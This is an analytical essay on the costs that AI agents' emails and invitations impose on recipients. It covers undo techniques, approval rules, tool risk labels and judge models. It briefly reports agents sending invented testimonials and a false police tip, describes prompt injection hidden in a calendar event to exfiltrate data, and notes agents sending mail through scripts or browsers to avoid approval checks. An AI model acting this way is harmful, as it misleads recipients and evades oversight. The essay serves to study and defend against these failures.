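A delivered message leaves a record, such as an email in an inbox or an entry on a calendar. Someone may then read it, learn something, and act on what they learned. To fully undo the message, the sender has to deal with all three, but the available tools mostly address the record.

Recalling an email can delete the record, but a recipient who has already read it still remembers what it said. The Philadelphia police had the false homicide tip in their records for weeks without knowing about it, so deleting it during that time would have undone almost everything. But if an agent sends one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the competitor can read the email, delete it as asked, and still bid slightly lower next time.

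A recipient's response is often even harder to reverse, and the recipient is usually the one who has to undo it. No later message could give Heifer International's staff back the time they spent answering the AI Village agents. A supplier who turned down another customer to keep Tuesday free can call that customer again, but by then the customer may have gone elsewhere.

The speed of a recall matters because the effects of an email or invitation usually build up in order. A recall within a minute may remove the email or invitation before anybody reads it, while a recall the next day may remove only the recipient's copy of something they have already acted on. If suppliers start using their own agents to read and answer mail, even a recall within a minute may come too late.

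### Real actions and compensating transactions

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents could send email. Databases group related changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. If a bank's computer takes money from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database can restore the first balance. But this works only while the effects stay inside the database.

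In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray distinguished actions that a system must be able to undo from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. One of his examples is a cash machine handing out money. The bank can correct the account balance, but it can't take back the cash. An email to a supplier is a real action once the supplier's server has accepted it. Systems usually delay real actions until the transaction is certain to go ahead.

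Gray also described how to correct a completed transaction that turns out to be wrong. The system leaves it in place and runs what he called a compensating transaction to make up for it, as an employer might pay an extra sum to someone it had underpaid. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built on this idea to run long jobs without locking other users out of the database for hours. They divided each job into shorter transactions, T1, T2 and so on, and gave each one a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. If the job fails after its third step, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order.

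Compensation offsets the effect of a step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. In one airline example, a step reserves a seat. To compensate, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the old number would leave out any bookings other people made in the meantime. This works well for seats because one cancelled reservation makes up for one booking.

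A saga works less well when its steps take up people's attention. Suppose the agent creates the suppliers' event (T1), emails them an agenda (T2), and then fails to find a free video line (T3). The saga would then withdraw the agenda by email (C2) and cancel the event (C1). The manager's calendar is clear again, and by the saga's rules the job has ended properly. But the two compensating steps have doubled the number of notices each supplier received from two to four, for a total of 48.

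### Why rewinding the agent doesn't help

Many agent systems save the agent's state as it works, including its conversation, notes and place in the task. If something goes wrong, the operator can return the agent to an earlier point and let it try again. This helps with a bad plan or a damaged file, but it has no effect on an email that has already been sent.

Research on fault tolerance, which studies how systems keep working after failures, explains why a sent message can't always be undone. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and colleagues, 2002) reviews ways to restart a group of communicating programs from saved states. If one program returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiving program may have to go back too. Otherwise it has a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. The designer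 can make both programs go back, but can't do the same to a printer, a cash machine or a person.

The survey calls the resulting difficulty the "output commit" problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it was in at the time of sending, whatever fails later. In practice, this means saving enough information before sending.

An agent that ignores this can make matters worse by returning to an earlier state. Suppose it invites the suppliers, crashes, and restarts from a state saved just before the invitation. Its notes now list the invitation as unsent, so it invites them again. The duplicate replies in the study by Shapira and colleagues had a similar cause. A permanent log that survives a restart would prevent many duplicates. But it wouldn't help with a message that was wrong the first time, and neither would output commit, which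 only ensures that a system's state after a restart is consistent with what it sent.

### Undo systems for agents

*GoEX* was an early attempt to build undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. Patil, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so they proposed letting the agent act first and having the user review the outcome. This is reasonable only if the user can reverse a bad outcome or the possible damage is limited, so GoEX offers both. To reverse actions, it can keep earlier versions of files, use a database's own transactions, and have a language model produce a call that reverses a call to an online service. When an action cannot be reversed, GoEX relies on restricting what the agent can reach.

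Reviewing the result afterwards is a sensible way to save effort when an agent changes a file on the manager's own computer, but it comes too late for an email to a stranger. The supplier may have read the email before the manager reviews it. The agent can delete the message from the manager's sent folder, but the supplier still has a copy. The remaining safeguard is GoEX's restrictions on access, which have to be in place before the agent sends the email.

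Later systems have made recovery more organised, but a sent message still cannot be fully undone. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents, with compensating steps for plans that fail partway through. In August 2025 the data-security company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a product for reversing agents' mistakes in files, databases and other systems that its customers control. Both could help a furniture maker whose agent had changed the wrong orders, but neither would give it access to a supplier's inbox to remove an email the agent had sent.

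The classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose are more useful here because a system can apply them before the agent acts. For example, the system can ask for approval before the agent invites twelve outside firms to a meeting, but let it rearrange the manager's own folders without asking.

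## Why the sender's approval leaves out the recipient's costs

When a system asks a manager to approve invitations to twelve outside suppliers, the manager will bear only part of the consequences of a mistake. The manager may have to apologise and rebook, but the suppliers may lose much more between them. The manager has no particular reason to add up their losses before approving, and may not know what they are.

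### What recipients lose

Every message takes some of its recipients' attention. They have to notice it, work out who sent it and decide what to do, even if they then delete it. That may take half a minute, which hardly matters for one message, but the time adds up across recipients and messages.

Checking a false claim takes longer and can involve more than one organisation. Any charity that checked the AI Village agents' claims about Heifer International would have used Heifer's time as well as its own. A mistaken meeting invitation can take up even more time. If all twelve suppliers keep the wrong hour free on Tuesday, one booking takes up twelve hours of working time.

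When a message exposes information, the person harmed may not be a recipient. For example, an email that a supplier never sees may reveal the supplier's prices to a competitor.

After several worthless or untrue messages, recipients also become more suspicious of the next one, even when its sender has done nothing wrong. For example, they trust a small firm's genuine enquiry less because of what other people's agents have sent.

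### How much it costs them

Spam is the extreme case of messages whose costs fall on recipients. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who took no part in the decision. Rao and Reiley divide the first figure by the second to get an "externality ratio" of around 100 to 1.

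The ratio is rough and probably too low. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and the costs would be much higher if firms did not already spend money to block spam. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimate that the ratio for spam is three times the ratio for car theft and at least 100 times the ratio for car pollution.

The furniture maker's invitation is nowhere near as bad as spam, which almost nobody wants, because a packaging firm may be very glad to hear from a new customer. Research on AI-written material at work is a closer comparison, although the senders are mostly colleagues and the material includes slides and reports as well as emails.

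Much of this research concerns "workslop", which the preprint *Workslop* defines as low-quality, mostly AI-generated content that appears to fulfil a task but lacks substance. The coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about it in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received some in the previous month and reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee.

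But AI doesn't account for all of the two hours, because a colleague's bad report takes time to deal with even when it was written without AI. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, the BetterUp scientist Alex Liebscher estimates that the sender's use of AI adds about 20 minutes. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI accounts for only about $32 of it. Both numbers also depend on people's memories of work they had already judged to be bad.

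*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. The survey covered any work from colleagues that employees suspected was AI-generated, not only bad work. Of the 299 employees who answered, 55% had handled such material, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled it (73% against 50%) but reported no more benefit. Some of the suspicions may have been wrong.

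In the same survey, technical staff also reported that their coding agents had saved them time that week in 91% of their evaluations, with a median of 10 hours. The question about savings covered only the respondent's own tool, so an employee whose agent saved ten hours would have answered "ten" even if colleagues' agents had taken up two hours of their time.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment in 66 firms, in which people with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email-related tasks. They may well have saved some of that time on incoming mail. AI can therefore reduce the work of receiving email as well as sending it, and a supplier with a good summarising tool would lose less time to the furniture maker's invitation than one without.

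On these numbers, an employer could easily come out ahead. But an employer both gains the time its staff save and loses the time they waste, so it has a reason to step in if the losses exceed the savings. Nobody is in that position between the furniture maker and its suppliers, because one company gains the manager's saved hour while twelve others lose the time spent reading the invitation.

Loss of trust is harder to measure in money. In the BetterUp survey, 42% of recipients trusted the sender less afterwards and about half thought the sender less capable, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

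Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work they receive. In 187 answers (18.9%), people objected that the sender had left them to check, cut or redo the work, a theme the researchers named "Your saving is the reader's bill". Another 15% described searching the text for signs that a person had looked at it. One employee said that after receiving such work, they would "be on guard for any future work from that person".

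These employees were answering an open question, so the percentages include only those who mentioned the problem unprompted. They are weak evidence of how many would have agreed if asked directly.

### When an assistant should act, ask or do nothing

In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out how a software assistant could decide whether to interrupt somebody. He tested the idea on a system that scheduled meetings from email, but his calculation left out the costs to recipients.

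LookOut, the system described in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. For each email the user opened, it estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead. Going ahead meant finding a date and time in the email, opening the calendar and filling in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If the email mentioned only a vague period, LookOut showed the whole week without selecting an hour.

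In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away".

To choose among the three options, Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome. Suppose *p* is the probability that the user wants the help. The expected value of acting is then:

*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

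The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. Acting is better once *p* passes the point where the two are equal. If *L* is what the user loses from unwanted action, compared with being left alone, and *B* is what the user gains from wanted action, that threshold is:

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If an assistant's mistakes do as much harm as its successes do good, it should act when it is more than 50% sure. If its mistakes do nine times as much harm, it should wait until it is 90% sure.

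Asking adds a middle option. A question is a small nuisance if the user wants nothing, and a small delay if the user wants the help. The values below are made up, but they have the usual pattern:

| | The user wants the help | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With these values, the assistant should do nothing when *p* is below about 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 75%, and act without asking above 75%.

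The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

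Every value in these examples is a value to the user. Horvitz's rule is that an agent should act only when acting has "greater expected value than inaction for the user". He also considered the user's attention, and measured how long people spent on emails of different lengths before they turned to the calendar so that LookOut could wait about that long before offering help.

Leaving out everyone but the user did little harm in LookOut's case. The user could edit an appointment before saving it, the appointment affected nobody else, and a bad guess annoyed the user only briefly. But an agent that creates an event with twelve guests takes up the attention of twelve people whom the table leaves out.

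An operator could add the recipients' costs to the calculation. Suppose counting the suppliers' costs from a wrong invitation lowers the value of unwanted action from 0.5 to 0. The threshold for acting without asking then rises from 75% to about 89%, so the agent asks more often. But it still asks the manager, who will answer according to their own wishes. And if the agent is already certain that the manager wants to write to 400 strangers, *p* is 1 and the agent goes ahead under the rule, unless the operator has also counted what the strangers lose when the action is one the manager wanted.

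### A check that is worth making, but not to the sender

A confirmation box takes time because the manager has to stop, read the invitation and look over the guest list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who counts the benefits, and a short calculation shows how large the difference is.

Suppose the agent's message has a fault with probability *q*. Checking it costs the sender *c* and catches a share *d* of faults, and the sender stops any message found faulty. A fault that gets through costs the sender *s*. Each of the *n* recipients loses *r* in attention to any message that arrives, and a further *h* if it is faulty.

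The check prevents a faulty message with probability *q* × *d*. Each time, it saves the sender *s*, so a sender who thinks only of their own costs wants the check when:

*q* × *d* × *s* > *c*

Stopping the message also saves each recipient *r* + *h*. Counting everyone, the check is worthwhile when:

*q* × *d* × (*s* + *n* × (*r* + *h*)) > *c*

The two conditions differ by *q* × *d* × *n* × (*r* + *h*), which is the part of the check's value that goes to recipients. This part grows with every address on the list, while the sender's part stays the same.

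This illustrative example values everyone's time at $50 an hour and assumes that 2% of the agent's messages are faulty and that a check catches half of the faults. The check costs the manager $0.50 (36 seconds), and a fault costs the manager $20 (about 24 minutes of apologising and rebooking). Each supplier loses $0.50 reading any message and another $10 (12 minutes) if it is faulty. Those 12 minutes are less than the extra 20 minutes that Liebscher attributes to AI in an instance of workslop, although a wrong invitation is a different sort of problem.

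The check stops a faulty message one time in a hundred. It is therefore worth $0.20 to the manager (1% of $20), which is less than the $0.50 it costs, but $1.46 to everyone together (1% of $146).

| Recipients | Value of the check to the sender | Value to everyone | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.31 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.41 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $0.20 | $0.52 | $0.50 |
| 12 | $0.20 | $1.46 | $0.50 |

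Counting everyone, the check pays for itself from three recipients on. The manager would not want it with three recipients, or with three hundred.

Over a hundred such invitations, a manager who skips the checks saves $50 of time and loses $20 to faults, a net gain of $30. The suppliers lose $126, about four dollars for each dollar the manager gains. That ratio is far below spam's 100 to 1, and most people wouldn't call the manager inconsiderate for skipping checks that cost the manager more than they save.

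The result does not depend heavily on the $10. With twelve suppliers, the check would still be worthwhile if a fault cost each of them anything over $2. The result depends more on how many faults the manager notices. If the check caught fewer than about 17% of them, it would not be worth its cost, even counting the benefit to everyone. This is a problem because a manager who has to make a check that is worth only 20 cents to them has good reason to do it quickly and badly.

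The calculation also assumes that the manager discards a faulty message. If the manager corrects and sends it instead, the suppliers still have to read it, and the value of the check falls from $1.46 to $1.40.

The confirmation box doesn't prompt the manager to consider the trouble to the twelve suppliers. Many people would take half a minute to spare strangers some trouble, but the manager may have delegated the job precisely to save those half minutes.

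### Errors and conflicts of interest

Even a check that is well worth making leaves most of the recipients' costs in place. Without the check, the twelve suppliers can expect to lose a total of $8.40: $6 in attention and $2.40 from the chance of a fault. The check removes $1.26 of that, or 15%. Most of the rest is the attention that even a faultless invitation requires, and only suppliers who want the business get something in return for it.

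Approval can prevent errors, which are messages the sender would have stopped if they had known the contents and recipients, such as an invitation for the wrong day or an email that sends one supplier's prices to another. The sender and the recipients both want to catch these, even if they disagree about how much effort to spend on it.

In a conflict of interest, by contrast, the sender knows exactly what the message contains and who will get it, and wants to send it even though the burden on recipients outweighs the total benefit to everyone.

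Suppose the agent proposes a second reminder to 400 packaging firms that ignored the first. The text is accurate and polite, and all the addresses are correct. The manager expects one extra reply, worth $60 to the furniture maker and another $60 to the firm that wins the order. Reading the reminder costs the 400 firms $0.50 each, or $200 in total. The reminder would create a combined loss of $80, but the manager approves it because the furniture maker would gain $60.

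A more careful manager would approve it too. It has no fault to find, so *q* is zero and the check benefits no one, whatever share of faults it catches. Showing the manager the full text or making them wait an hour would not change the decision, because neither changes what the manager stands to gain.

Commercial spammers know what they are sending and have every reason to approve it, even when it burdens recipients. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) ask what policy would get messages sent when they bring a net benefit to sender and recipient combined. They propose letting recipients name a price that the sender must risk. Unlike a confirmation box, this changes the sender's incentives.

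Many real messages are partly errors and partly conflicts. A scrupulous person reviewing the AI Village agents' emails about their puzzle game would have removed the invented testimonials. Someone keen to promote the game might have let a flattering exaggeration pass, because it hurt only the people who believed it. Approvers can be expected to catch only what they regard as faults, so they may catch a smaller share of what recipients would call faults than of what the sender would.

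The manager's invitation contains a milder example. Showing the suppliers one another's addresses is an error if the manager didn't notice the guest list, but a conflict of interest if the manager noticed and thought visible competition might lower prices. The manager could approve the invitation through the same confirmation box in either case.

### People send unwanted email too

The calculation isn't specific to AI. It would apply equally to a manager who dictated the invitation to a human assistant, and people wasted one another's time by email long before agents could. Liebscher's estimate supports this objection, since recipients would have spent most of the two hours that workslop takes up on the sender's bad work anyway. Workslop also needs a person to send it, and 53% of employees admit to doing so at least some of the time, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*.

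The objection is right about the incentives, which are old. But agents change two of the quantities.

One of the recipient's costs is checking an email that the sender approved without reading. A person who types an email roughly checks it while writing, without extra effort. They may still get the day wrong, but they probably know what the email is about. When an agent writes the email, reading it becomes a separate task that the sender can skip. Of the Microsoft employees who answered the question about good practice, 63.6% said that senders should read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on. Few people would have thought this worth saying about an email that a colleague had typed. One employee called it disrespectful when a co-worker makes them do "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it".

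Kate Niederhoffer and her colleagues described the same shift in a Harvard Business Review article that Willison quoted on his blog in September 2025. They wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

Agents also increase the number of messages. Spending five minutes on an email to a stranger costs the sender about $4 at $50 an hour, so people write only when they expect to gain more than that. This unintentionally protected recipients by limiting how many messages they received. If an agent can write the email for five cents, the sender gains from any message worth six, even if reading it costs the recipient fifty cents. Some of the extra messages will benefit both sides. For example, an enquiry worth $2 to a small firm and $5 to its supplier would not have been worth writing by hand, but is worth sending through an agent.

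Bulk mail was already cheap to send, but recipients can usually recognise and delete it at a glance. An agent can look up each person and open with a remark about their work, so the recipient has to read further before learning that the sender wants something.

### Senders care about their reputation

A manager who annoys twelve suppliers may get worse prices next year, and most managers know that. If recipients' losses also hurt the sender in this way, the sender already has a reason to avoid causing them.

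Suppose a fraction *f* of what recipients lose eventually returns to the sender as lost goodwill. The sender then wants the check when *q* × *d* × (*s* + *f* × *n* × (*r* + *h*)) exceeds *c*. With the figures for the twelve suppliers, the manager would choose to check without anyone requiring it once *f* passed about 24%.

Among people who work together, the fraction could well be that high. The drop in trust that the BetterUp survey found hurts a sender when the recipient is on the same team and may help decide on a promotion. The six suppliers who already sell to the furniture maker are in a similar position, since both sides expect to deal with each other again. Yet more than half of the employees in the BetterUp survey admitted to sending workslop, so the risk of losing trust doesn't deter everyone, even among colleagues.

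Reputation protects strangers much less. The four suppliers from the trade directory do no business with the furniture maker, so they have none to cut back. If they delete the invitation without replying, the manager never learns that it annoyed them and may take their silence for lack of interest. A manager who can find four more firms in the same directory loses very little by annoying these.

Recipients also have to blame the right sender. Some people blamed Anthropic for the email to Rob Pike, and anyone irritated by the iLands emails that Sebo described to Koebler presumably blamed iLands more than any one of its users.

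Labelling messages as AI-written helps recipients decide how closely to read them, but it could weaken this penalty further. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read an apology or a message blaming someone, with or without a label saying that AI had helped to write it. They then judged how likely the message was to come from a warm or a cold person. They treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

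A sender who writes a sincere apology with AI gets less credit for it, though a sender whose agent is rude or careless may also get less blame if recipients put some of it on the software. The scenarios were hypothetical and the participants had lost nothing themselves, so people with a real grievance may be less forgiving.

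## Deciding which actions need approval

The manager's agent might make 40 tool calls to arrange the supplier meeting. It searches the mailbox, opens old threads, looks up firms in a directory and checks the calendar. Only the last call, which creates the event, reaches the suppliers. If the software asked the manager to approve all 40, approval fatigue could set in before the last one, so somebody has to decide which calls need approval.

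The developer can set a fixed rule in advance, for example that the agent must always ask before using a certain tool. The developer can also have a second AI model judge each action just before it happens, or rely on the agent's training to make it stop and ask.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often people would be interrupted if only irreversible actions needed approval. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to run agents on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic's example was an email to a customer.

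Requiring approval only for irreversible calls would therefore stop an agent about 8 times in every 1,000 calls. An agent that made 500 calls a day would ask its user for approval about four times daily, which most managers could tolerate.

An office agent would probably ask for approval more often. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times before anything leaves the computer. If none of those calls were irreversible, about 16 per 1,000 of the remaining calls would be. The manager's agent, with one invitation in 40 calls, would ask 25 times per 1,000 calls, still far less often than if it asked before every call.

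These rates are rough because Claude judged each call from the context it could see, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not check the underlying data by hand. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. The sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and because it consists of single calls, it can't show how many irreversible actions a typical task involves.

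Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where a risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Automatic meeting reminders to participants scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk.

A low risk score is reasonable for a reminder to people who have agreed to a meeting. But Claude scored each call separately, so it couldn't tell that a recipient had already received five reminders that week, or 40 emails from other people's agents, as Jeff Sebo had. If a developer required approval only for scores above 3, most reminders would go out without approval, however many there were.

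### Labels on tools

The simplest fixed rules go by the tool. The Model Context Protocol has four labels that a tool's developer can attach to it:

| Label | What it means | Assumed if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
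| Open-world | The tool can deal with outside entities | Yes |

Software that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol team (2026) says that the labels are most commonly used to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, the software might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one.

This works well for a tool that deletes files, but sending an email only adds a message to the recipient's inbox and a copy to the sender's sent folder. The protocol's documentation for developers contrasts destructive tools with those that make "only additive updates", so a developer could honestly label a tool for sending email as not destructive. If the manager's software asked for approval only before using tools labeled destructive, it would ask before deleting an old draft but not before emailing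 400 strangers.

OpenAI has published two definitions of a destructive tool, and they differ on whether a tool that sends email counts as one. Its *Reference* for developers defines a destructive tool as one that may delete or overwrite the user's data, which sending an email does not do. *Build an MCP server* defines it as one that can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse, and a sent email fits that definition. A developer who read only the *Reference* could leave the "destructive" label off an email tool and believe they had followed the rules.

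OpenAI says the labels help ChatGPT decide when to ask for confirmation, so the choice of label affects what users see. One developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, that ChatGPT showed a confirmation box on the web and on iPhones before running a deletion tool labelled destructive, but blocked the tool on Android. OpenAI reviews the labels on tools that developers submit, including tools that send or post, and says wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection.

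The open-world label seems more relevant because it concerns the outside world, but it also applies to web searches, which contact nobody. OpenAI adds that a private account is not open-world merely because another company hosts it. An email account might seem to fit that exception, even though it can send messages to anyone with an address.

Google gives its tool for drafting emails the same four labels as its tool for creating events. A rule based only on these labels would therefore treat an unsent draft the same as an invitation to twelve firms.

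Some people want better labels. A second Model Context Protocol (2026) post discusses a label for tools that can send data outside the system, with email as its first example, and another for tools whose effects the user can undo. Together, these labels would describe a sent email much better than "destructive" does. By July 2026, a Model Context Protocol working group had six proposals to consider for changing the labels.

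Even an accurate label describes the tool rather than the particular call, so the calendar tool would have the same label whether or not an event has guests. The software also has to trust whoever wrote the label, and a dishonest developer can mark any tool as read-only.

### A rule based on whom the action reaches

A better rule would require approval for any action that reaches someone other than the sender, whether by delivering a message to them, asking for their time, changing their calendar or giving them access to something. The table compares this rule with rules on destructive tools and on irreversible actions, using the protocol's narrow meaning of "destructive".

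| Action | Stopped by a rule on destructive tools? | Stopped by a rule on irreversible actions? | Stopped by a rule on reaching others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft email | No | No | No |
| Deleting the manager's only copy of a file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Creating an event without guests | No | No | No |
| Creating an event with twelve guests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emailing a supplier | No | Yes | Yes |
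| Giving a supplier access to a document without notifying anyone | No | No, until somebody opens it | Yes |
| Sending the police a tip through a web form | No | Yes | Yes |

The new rule covers invitations, shared documents and web forms as well as email, and the developer doesn't have to predict every kind of harm. For example, it would have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and with no approver present, the gate would have blocked the tip. The rule does not protect the manager's own files, so the software still needs a rule about deletion.

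To apply the rule, the software must check the call's arguments. For a new email, it checks whether any address, including those in the Cc and Bcc fields, belongs to someone other than the user. For a reply to everyone or an existing draft, it may first have to fetch the thread or draft to read the addresses. For a calendar event, it checks the guest list, including when the agent wants to move an existing event. It usually can't determine who will read a web form, so it is safest to stop every submission except on sites the operator has listed.

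The developer also has to decide who counts as an outsider. The Model Context Protocol team notes that "external" might mean outside a company's network or merely outside the user's own computer. When deciding which emails and invitations need approval, the developer should count everyone except the sender as an outsider, since colleagues can be recipients too. An employer might reasonably choose a less strict rule for messages between its own staff.

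#### Exceptions to the rule

The rule needs exceptions for agents that do little except write to people. A customer-service agent that answers 300 enquiries a day would need 300 approvals a day, and whoever gave them would soon stop reading the messages.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a way to decide which actions need approval. The software first checks a list of forbidden actions, which it always blocks, and then a list of permitted actions, which it carries out immediately. It sends anything on neither list to a person for approval. Because the software checks the forbidden list first, it blocks any action that appears on both lists.

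The furniture maker could forbid its agent to send any supplier's price list outside the company. It could let the agent answer a question without approval if the reply goes only to the person who asked, because that person is expecting one. The manager would have to approve everything else sent to other people, including the invitation to the twelve suppliers. An exception for "routine messages" would depend on what the sender finds routine rather than on what the recipient has asked for, and the second reminder to 400 firms might easily qualify.

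Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by whether they can be undone and by how much damage they would do if wrong. The second test depends heavily on whose interests are counted. *sendGmailMessage*, from the security company PolicyLayer, rates an agent's tool for sending Gmail messages as only a medium risk. It acknowledges that email can be misused for spam, phishing or harassment, but says the effects are "typically contained to the message recipients". That reasoning makes some sense for a company protecting its own systems, but harm to recipients is a reason to rate the tool higher if the aim is to protect them.

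#### Ways around the rule

A rule that checks only the email tool would miss emails that the agent sends with a short script or, as in AI Village, through a browser. The Model Context Protocol team advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or an isolated environment rather than rely on labels. For example, an operator could block the agent's computer from every mail service except one that applies the approval rule.

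The same post describes what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, encounters text from untrusted people, and can send information out. Someone can hide instructions in that text to make the agent send them the private data. Users often create this combination by accident when they connect tools from several companies. In one demonstration, researchers hid such instructions in the description of a calendar event.

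A single email account gives an agent private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Under one proposed defence, once the agent has read something untrusted, the software requires approval for any action that could send data out. An email agent meets that condition as soon as it opens a message from a stranger. From then on, this defence would require much the same approvals as the rule on reaching other people, although its purpose is to prevent data leaks.

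### A second model that judges each action

Fixed rules are hard to apply to buttons on web pages. A click might open a menu or send a message, but the software controlling the browser may receive only the click's position. A second model can predict from the page what the click will do.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that is meant to have a person review actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. Its developers sorted each type of action in advance. They classed uploading a file as always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, and scrolling as never irreversible, so the agent does it immediately. Clicking a button might be either, so a language model examines each proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

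An agent that uses webmail sends an email by clicking a button, so the judging model determines whether the user sees the email before it is sent. Mozannar and colleagues also let users list the websites that the agent may visit without approval. This limits where the agent can click, but a manager who wants help with email will have listed the webmail site, so the list won't stop the agent from sending emails there.

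They had some reason to worry about people other than the user. Citing work on an earlier system, they warn that agents may send government agencies freedom of information requests that their users never wanted. Agency staff would then have to deal with them.

#### How well models recognise risky actions

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could make this kind of judgment. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or booking a test drive, have significant or irreversible effects and may involve other people. This definition therefore takes recipients into account, which the narrow meaning of "destructive" does not.

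The researchers showed each model a web page and a proposed action, and asked it to label the action's risk. The most important result for recipients is the share of high-risk actions that the model recognised as high-risk. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the set of websites and whether it worked from screenshots or text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised between 38% and 59%.

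A model can catch more high-risk actions by treating every action as risky. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, caught 64% to 80% of high-risk actions when it worked from screenshots. But it correctly labelled at most 22% of low-risk actions, so a user who relied on it might well have faced many unnecessary approval requests.

Training on the labelled examples raised the share of high-risk actions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, caught from 20% to 76%, and raised its overall accuracy from 37% to 80%. It caught only 67% of high-risk actions on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of its training. That is worrying for recipients, because people use social sites to contact one another.

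All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. But Zheng and colleagues consider even a guard that misses only one in 20 risky actions intolerable for payments and legal commitments.

When irreversible actions are rare, even a good judge can ask more needless questions than useful ones. Suppose that 8 calls in 1,000 are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and that a judge catches 76% of them. It stops six and misses two. If it also wrongly stops 5% of the other 992 calls, the user gets about 50 needless questions along with the six useful ones. A judge that caught 99% and wrongly stopped only 1% would still ask about ten needless questions for every eight useful ones. A fixed rule on a dedicated email tool involves no guesswork, so it makes sense to use a judge only for actions that such a rule can't decide, as Magentic-UI does.

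Many of the mistakes that Zheng and colleagues examined occurred because models failed to predict what a button would do. Models labelled a "Checkout" button as high-risk when it did not yet place the order. They also flagged intermediate steps in an American passport application, although nothing irreversible happens until the agent presses "Submit". If an agent asks for approval too early, a manager who approves the first page of a form may think they have approved the whole form.

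A judge given only the page and the proposed click also can't determine whether the recipient agreed to the contact. It would give the same label to an email to a supplier who asked to hear about packaging and an email to a stranger from the trade directory. A developer could let the judge search the mailbox for earlier correspondence, but its label would still be based on a guess about what the six existing suppliers would accept.

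### The agent's own judgement

An agent can also stop when no rule or judge requires it to. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

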